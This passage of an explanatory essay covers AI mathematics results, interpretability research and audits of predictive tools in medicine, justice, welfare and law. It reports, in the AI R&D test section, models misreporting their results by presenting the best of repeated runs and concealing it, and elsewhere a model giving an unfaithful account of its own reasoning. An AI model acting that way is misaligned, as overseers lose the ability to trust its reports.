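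Later models have become far better at long sequences of moves in unfamiliar games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and its later model Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. That progress is hard to reconcile with the kind of fixed limit on reasoning that the Apple paper proposed. A model that can run programs also no longer has to carry out a thousand moves by itself.

### Mathematics with no answer to copy

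FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 contains the research-level ones. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of that tier. The best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. Astra also solved the last problem in the set that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

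The people who wrote those problems knew the answers, which could have leaked. Unsolved problems avoid this concern because nobody has the answers. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof used a method no human had thought of. Epoch has since built a test entirely from unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved in August 2026, that a system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

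The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a smooth estimate.

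In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the attempt, which drew on earlier mathematicians' research, raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

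Claude could not have found this proof in a published source, because none existed. Williams mentions a 900-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with some mathematicians months earlier. The draft became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it.

### What Alpöge, Claude and the checkers contributed

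By his own account, Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. The approach derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem. Claude then did much of the technical work, including in a branch of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered, and made suggestions that astonished him. The August attempt failed without this plan, but the models may also have improved between the two attempts, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to his guidance.

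Mathematicians had already added a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. This matters because a model that wrote its own statement could have made the problem subtly easier. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after its release. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers to confirm every step.

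The checkers established that the proof is correct, regardless of who or what found it. A checker can also help during a search by making an unreliable source of steps reliable. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 steps and each attempt at a step is valid half the time. The chance of getting every step right on the first try is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but with a checker after every step, about 2,000 attempts are enough. However, a checker also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, so it could not have determined which steps to take.

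A correct proof can also be too hard for people to follow. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, soon rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed its checks. Rubinstein, a number theorist, has also been writing a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems. Its 265-page second draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright, some of which are supported by the Lean code.

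### A training method that two models failed to find

A month before the Riemann proof, Epoch reported a much less impressive result in a field where models might be expected to excel. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a better way to train language models. The standard for comparison was a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that technique. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a good existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

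Sol's method achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure was only 15% when training times were equal and only legitimate improvements were counted. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If luck typically moves a score by one point either way, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the method is useless. Transcripts show that both models identified this problem before going ahead. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

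The published technique was probably in the newer models' training data, so the test measured how well they could implement it more than whether they could invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the technique, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several bad results, and neither model matched the original. This suggests that the models lacked more than the right insight, since they also had trouble making a known one work.

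Several factors could explain the contrast with the Riemann proof. Lean accepts or rejects a step definitively, while a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result. Zitnik drew the same distinction between mathematics and biomedicine. Claude also had an expert's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the models in Epoch's test worked alone. Epoch tested only one invention, on a limited budget, so its result is weak evidence that models cannot invent things in general.

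### How much of the pattern-matching charge survives

Language models have solved problems whose answers were not in their training text, so the claim that they can only repeat or lightly edit answers from that text is false. The description of a model as "haphazardly" stitching words together is also wrong. If even one line in a million of Alpöge's proof had contained an error, the proof would have had about 17 errors, and the checkers would have rejected it.

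The Riemann proof probably does recombine known techniques, as a critic could object. It builds on Stepanov's method and a great deal of published mathematics, but human proofs also build on earlier ones. The claim that models only interpolate between training examples was useful because it predicted that they would fail on problems unlike those examples. If that claim is broadened to include a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, it no longer predicts failure in mathematics. The proof does not show what kind of process inside the network produced its steps.

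Mancoridis and colleagues' narrower claim, that success on one task supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person, is better supported. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis could be trusted not to present the luckiest of several identical experiments as an improvement, or at least to know better. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

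Even between mathematics and software engineering, the best model in one field may not be the best in the other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's combined scale for mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Hong and colleagues gave both models some of Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to human staff. Both models averaged only 65%, which an employer could not have predicted from a score of 97.6% on research mathematics.

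## What has been found inside language models

Test scores don't show how a model reached its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the calculations inside trained networks. They use three methods, each giving stronger evidence than the last: reading information from a network's activity, changing that activity to see whether the answer changes, and tracing the steps that lead to an answer.

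### Reading information from activity

Decoding uses probes like those that read the Othello board. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of the model's activations (the numbers its units output), w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score indicates that the text has some property, such as mentioning a politician.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, points out that a model may not use the information a probe finds, which may be left over from earlier processing. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong answer, a probe of its last layer could still identify the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

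Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity for the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from it. In the last layer, probes could read the count from this activity, but replacing it no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that when a language model had to answer "true" or "false", many of the patterns a probe relied on reflected the model's state without causing its answer.

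### Changing activity and tracing steps

Researchers must find a concept before they can edit it. This is difficult because a language model seems to represent more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. One solution is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. The autoencoder's units often respond to one recognisable concept each, which researchers call a feature.

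*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature can therefore affect what the model writes. But it never reaches that level in normal use, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers.

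Circuit tracing aims to find the whole chain of steps between a model's prompt and its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, dropped the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by editing that model's activity.

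### A network that adds by rotating

One of the most complete explanations of how a network works is for a much simpler system. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

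It learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock.

1. It converts each number a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the two rotations using the formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. A total above 112 simply goes past a full turn, so the network never has to subtract 113.
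3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.

A single slow circle would barely separate neighbouring answers. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998. The network instead used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 52, the answer 12 scores −0.97, though 11 still scores 0.88. If all five circles count equally, the scores add up to 5 for the correct answer, about −2 for 12 and about 0 for 11.

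The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

During its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers and did badly on other pairs. It developed the rotation method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test loss hardly changed. Its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100% only after that, as it shed the memorised answers. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". This jump depended on a penalty for large weights, which favoured the rotation method because that method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Judged by an ordinary test, the network would have seemed to be only memorising for thousands of passes while it was already building a general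 method.

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain this one small network, and their explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same sums.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer. One had an intermediate step, identifying Texas as the state. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other route was a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

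Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer.

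For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu wrote 100 such questions, half about American states and half about countries, and traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered them. Another language model grouped the features and found the intermediate state or country in 97 cases, and people found it in two of the other three. Suppressing the intermediate step made the correct answer less likely and doubling its strength made it more likely, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

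*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) suggests caution about inferring a model's steps from a correct answer. It tested models on questions that required a fact from each of two documents, and also asked about each step separately. Models sometimes answered the full question correctly but failed the first step, at a rate of 25% for questions in Arabic and 33% for questions in Chinese. The first document still contributed to those answers, so the models may have used its information without being able to state it.

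### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths instead. One estimated the sum as about 92. The other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. They attribute this mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, while its explanations imitate those that people wrote.

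A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of what it did. In this example, the model gave its explanation after answering. Steps that a model writes out before answering can at least affect the answer, but they can also mislead. In another case, the researchers found that the model had started from a target answer and invented an intermediate value that would lead to it.

The memorised rule about 6 and 9 was surprisingly general. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model had only memorised the citation, the edit should not have changed the year in this way.

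### How much tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly. It also takes the model's attention as given, so it cannot explain why the model linked one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover attention. With the original method, at least, a step missing from the diagram might still have been present in the model.

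The researchers also chose which examples to publish, and they call these "a biased sample". Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later described replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, so the findings no longer depend on one laboratory. Patel and colleagues partly answered the objection about selection by reporting on all 100 of their questions, but these were simple questions of a type earlier researchers had already traced successfully. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, their automatic labels were too coarse to show the known method.

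They also traced 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out ten for people to review. In one of the two that proved interesting, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model seemed to be preparing to name a river. Such results show that a mechanism exists, but not how often models use it.

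### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections, and distinguish three grades of it by what a model connects. This is a model-based account in Chen and colleagues' terms.

| Grade | What the model connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | Concepts, in ways that match the facts | Recall of facts such as Michael Jordan's sport, and the Othello board |
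| Principled | Many facts, through one rule that generates them | The rotation method for modular addition |

The evidence for the first grade comes from a large language model, but the main example for the third is a tiny network that learned only one kind of sum. Claude's method for ordinary addition is a weaker example, since it combines an estimate with a memorised table. Beckmann and Queloz also separate principles that a model learned in training from those it can discover while working on a new problem. They doubted that language models were good at making such discoveries, noting that the models had struggled with an earlier set of ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that doubt harder to justify.

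A more basic objection is that these internal patterns may not represent anything. A climate simulation can produce jet streams that someone could detect in its numbers, but few people would say it understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and uses it to choose moves. They acknowledge a further dispute about whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features or sometimes produce statistical artefacts.

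Whether something counts as a world model can also depend on the definition. The Texas step might not count by the criteria of Li and colleagues, since a simple probe could use the words of the question alone to output "Texas" whenever "Dallas" appears. Yet the edits show that Claude uses this step. It is possible to predict whether the model will give the right capital without deciding whether "Texas" is part of a world model.

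### Sound methods beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A model that learns a better method need not drop a cruder one unless training penalises the cruder one, as the penalty on large weights did with memorised answers. It can run both in parallel, as Claude did with the two routes to the answer "Austin".

Researchers can partly separate the mechanisms a model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. In an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, removing the weights that mattered for only a few inputs made a model worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

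A model can contain a sound method and still be swayed by a shortcut. Other researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. The model tends to accept that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept the equally valid argument that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. Someone who had found only the logical circuit would have expected the model to accept both.

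Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a sound mechanism in a language model does not justify the trust we would place in a person who had grasped the same principle. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a single explanation that covers many cases. That is a generous description of how people usually reason, but the point about models doesn't depend on it, because a sound mechanism guarantees a correct answer only if it determines the output.

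This suggests looking for failures on questions where the shortcut and the sound method give different answers. They usually agree on ordinary questions, so a high score there doesn't show which one the model used. The larger Kansas City, for example, is in Missouri, so asking for the capital of its state would reveal more than asking the same question about Dallas. Finding the state first and then its capital gives Jefferson City, while a shortcut based on the city's name gives Topeka, the capital of Kansas. However, someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can design such a test.

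## The record of predictive tools in use

Hospitals, courts and armies sometimes discover that a tool relies on a shortcut only after it has tested well and then performed badly in use. An audit compares many predictions with what happened, so it can measure how often a tool is wrong. A single incident, such as a judge noticing a fake citation, shows only that the tool can fail.

### A sepsis alert that was usually false

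Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a tool that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the tool.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The tool's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in about 6.6% of the stays. The tool raised an alert in 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alert in 83% of the others (its specificity).

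Those three percentages determine how many alerts are true. For every 1,000 stays:

1. Sepsis occurs in 66 stays and does not occur in 934.
2. The tool raises an alert in 33% of the 66, or about 22 stays.
3. It raises a false alert in 17% of the 934, or about 159 stays.
4. Of the 181 stays with an alert, 22 involve sepsis, which is 12%.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

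Even if the tool had caught all 66 cases and raised the same false alerts, only 29% of its alerts would have been true, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. Doctors also learned little from the alerts. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the tool and not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Singh gives two reasons for the poor result in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but an alert is most useful before they do. The Michigan team therefore ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened.

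The definition of sepsis can greatly change the result. Another hospital identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, set a slightly lower threshold, and measured a sensitivity of 86%, with 34% of alerts being true. The result also depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

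### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the old version ran silently for comparison. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases.

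| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were true. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a smaller share of true alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The right threshold also varied, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's setting would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

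The table counts each visit once, but in practice the tool produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis developed it in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and the tool gives no reliable score without one. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

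Epic says, in a statement quoted by the reporter Vaidya, that it already advises customers to test and customise locally. Yet according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated needs. Some chose these patients with a commercial tool that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that developers use in training in place of the one that matters. Ziad Obermeyer, who led an audit of the tool, explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is attractive because it summarises many health needs in one number and is already in the records.

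*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 audit by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

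The tool predicted costs reasonably well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Even a tool that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still have been biased, and an accuracy test based on costs would have missed the bias.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. When the researchers and the company retrained the tool to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, according to Walter, an editor at HealthExec. They changed only the label the model was trained to predict.

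Optum, which sold the tool, nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading". Its reason, according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, was that health systems use much more than the cost score to select patients. That is a fair point about who finally received help, but it doesn't affect the finding about the score.

### Predicting arrests

Some American judges see a risk score called COMPAS when they decide about bail or sentences. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online who had no training in criminal justice. They used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, which showed who was arrested again within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving their age, sex and criminal history, and predicted whether each would be rearrested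 in that time.

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no new arrest | About 55% |
| One untrained person, on average | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 untrained people | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using only age and number of previous convictions | 67% |

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had mentioned. It also said their result confirmed that COMPAS predicts about as well as other accepted methods. This is true, but it is a weak reason for a court to buy a secret formula when a public one with two inputs predicts equally well.

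The comparison somewhat favored the human participants, because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and got similar results, but when they withheld this feedback, the participants did worse than COMPAS.

COMPAS wrongly predicted a new arrest for 40% of Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 25% of White ones. The untrained participants had similar error rates, 37% and 27%, although nobody had told them the defendants' race. Age and criminal history carry much of the same information as race. An arrest is also a proxy label for a crime and depends partly on where the police patrol.

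### 160 teams and six outcomes

A better method might have found patterns that COMPAS missed. In work published in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this idea on life outcomes more generally. They gave researchers data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children from birth. The data included nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld many of the actual outcomes so they could score the predictions.

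The contest drew 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is 89% as large as the error from predicting the average (√(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89), and at 0.05 it is 97% as large. A simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners.

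The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team was wrong about the same families. This suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did. A few thousand families is a small training set by current standards, so larger datasets might allow better predictions, but they would still omit events after the last interview, such as an accident or the arrival of a helpful teacher.

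### Welfare applications and police patrols

Amsterdam took unusual care with Smart Check, a tool meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The city chose a readable model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, with 15 inputs that excluded nationality. An early version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap nearly disappeared.

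In a 2023 trial on new applications, the bias reversed, and the tool wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the tool. Although people could read the model, no one had foreseen how it would treat the new applicants.

Predictions about places can also perform poorly. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Each named a small area and a shift in which a crime was likely. Fewer than 100 of them, under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. The predictions were therefore of little use for directing patrols, and the department said that it had hardly used them. They could still have been better than chance,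 since even a tool that beats chance produces mostly false alerts when the event is rare, as with sepsis.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

Lawyers ran into a different failure when they began using chatbots for research. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the citations after the other side challenged them.

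The researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Some of it may disappear as he finds more cases from recent quarters.

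Even a complete count would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but 0.02% of ten million. Courts also miss some false citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar warning about a British collection. People without a lawyer account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%, but this does not show which group makes more mistakes per filing.

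Measuring a hallucination rate requires asking a known number of questions and checking every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that did this for specialised legal research tools. The tools look up documents before answering, yet 17% to 33% of their answers contained hallucinations. Looking up documents avoids the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues proved for facts a model has to remember, but a model can still misreport a document it has retrieved.

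Penalties have grown since *Mata*. A Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert told Law Times was the highest such figure in the country (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. Some courts have also changed their rules. The UNC Law Library mentions one that now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

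Such a rule does not catch every error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations to them. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct his inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

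### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The American military was using Maven, a system supplied by Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence and suggests targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a target.

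The public does not have an official account of the cause. Mabourakh (2026) complained in July, in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, that the government was withholding a finished inquiry, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what is known comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter post. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, though the post's headline mentions only AI.

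According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, but we can't tell from them whether that person checked the recommendation or approved it out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

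According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both companies have a stake in these answers, and only the unpublished inquiry could confirm or contradict them.

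One strike is not enough to tell whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars. Harm to civilians rose after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, so the rise may have had other causes.

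### Failures that better understanding would have prevented

Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so counting them would not show which cause of failure is most common. They can still help distinguish failures caused by a tool's poor understanding of its subject from failures with other causes.

| Case | Main cause |
|---|---|
| First sepsis alert | Wrong target, then distribution shift between hospitals |
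| Score for extra care | Wrong target |
| COMPAS and Fragile Families | Outcome that is hard to predict |
| Smart Check | Probably distribution shift |
| Invented citations | Hallucination, then misuse by people who did not check |
| Minab | Stale data and misuse, according to Bloomberg's sources |

Better understanding would have helped most with distribution shift. A sepsis model that had captured how infection damages organs, as well as how one hospital's patients and staff behave, should do better when the patients change. But it would first need the right target. If a model is trained to predict when doctors order antibiotics, learning more about doctors' habits improves its measured accuracy but doesn't help the patients they overlook. The cost score is a clearer example, because a better understanding of spending would have reproduced unequal spending more exactly. A person had to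 notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict, because a narrow tool has no information about why its users want the prediction.

In the Fragile Families contest, the data probably lacked much of what decided a child's future. Better understanding can't recover facts that the data don't reflect. A tool that understood this limit could at least have reported its uncertainty, which might have discouraged officials from acting on small differences between scores.

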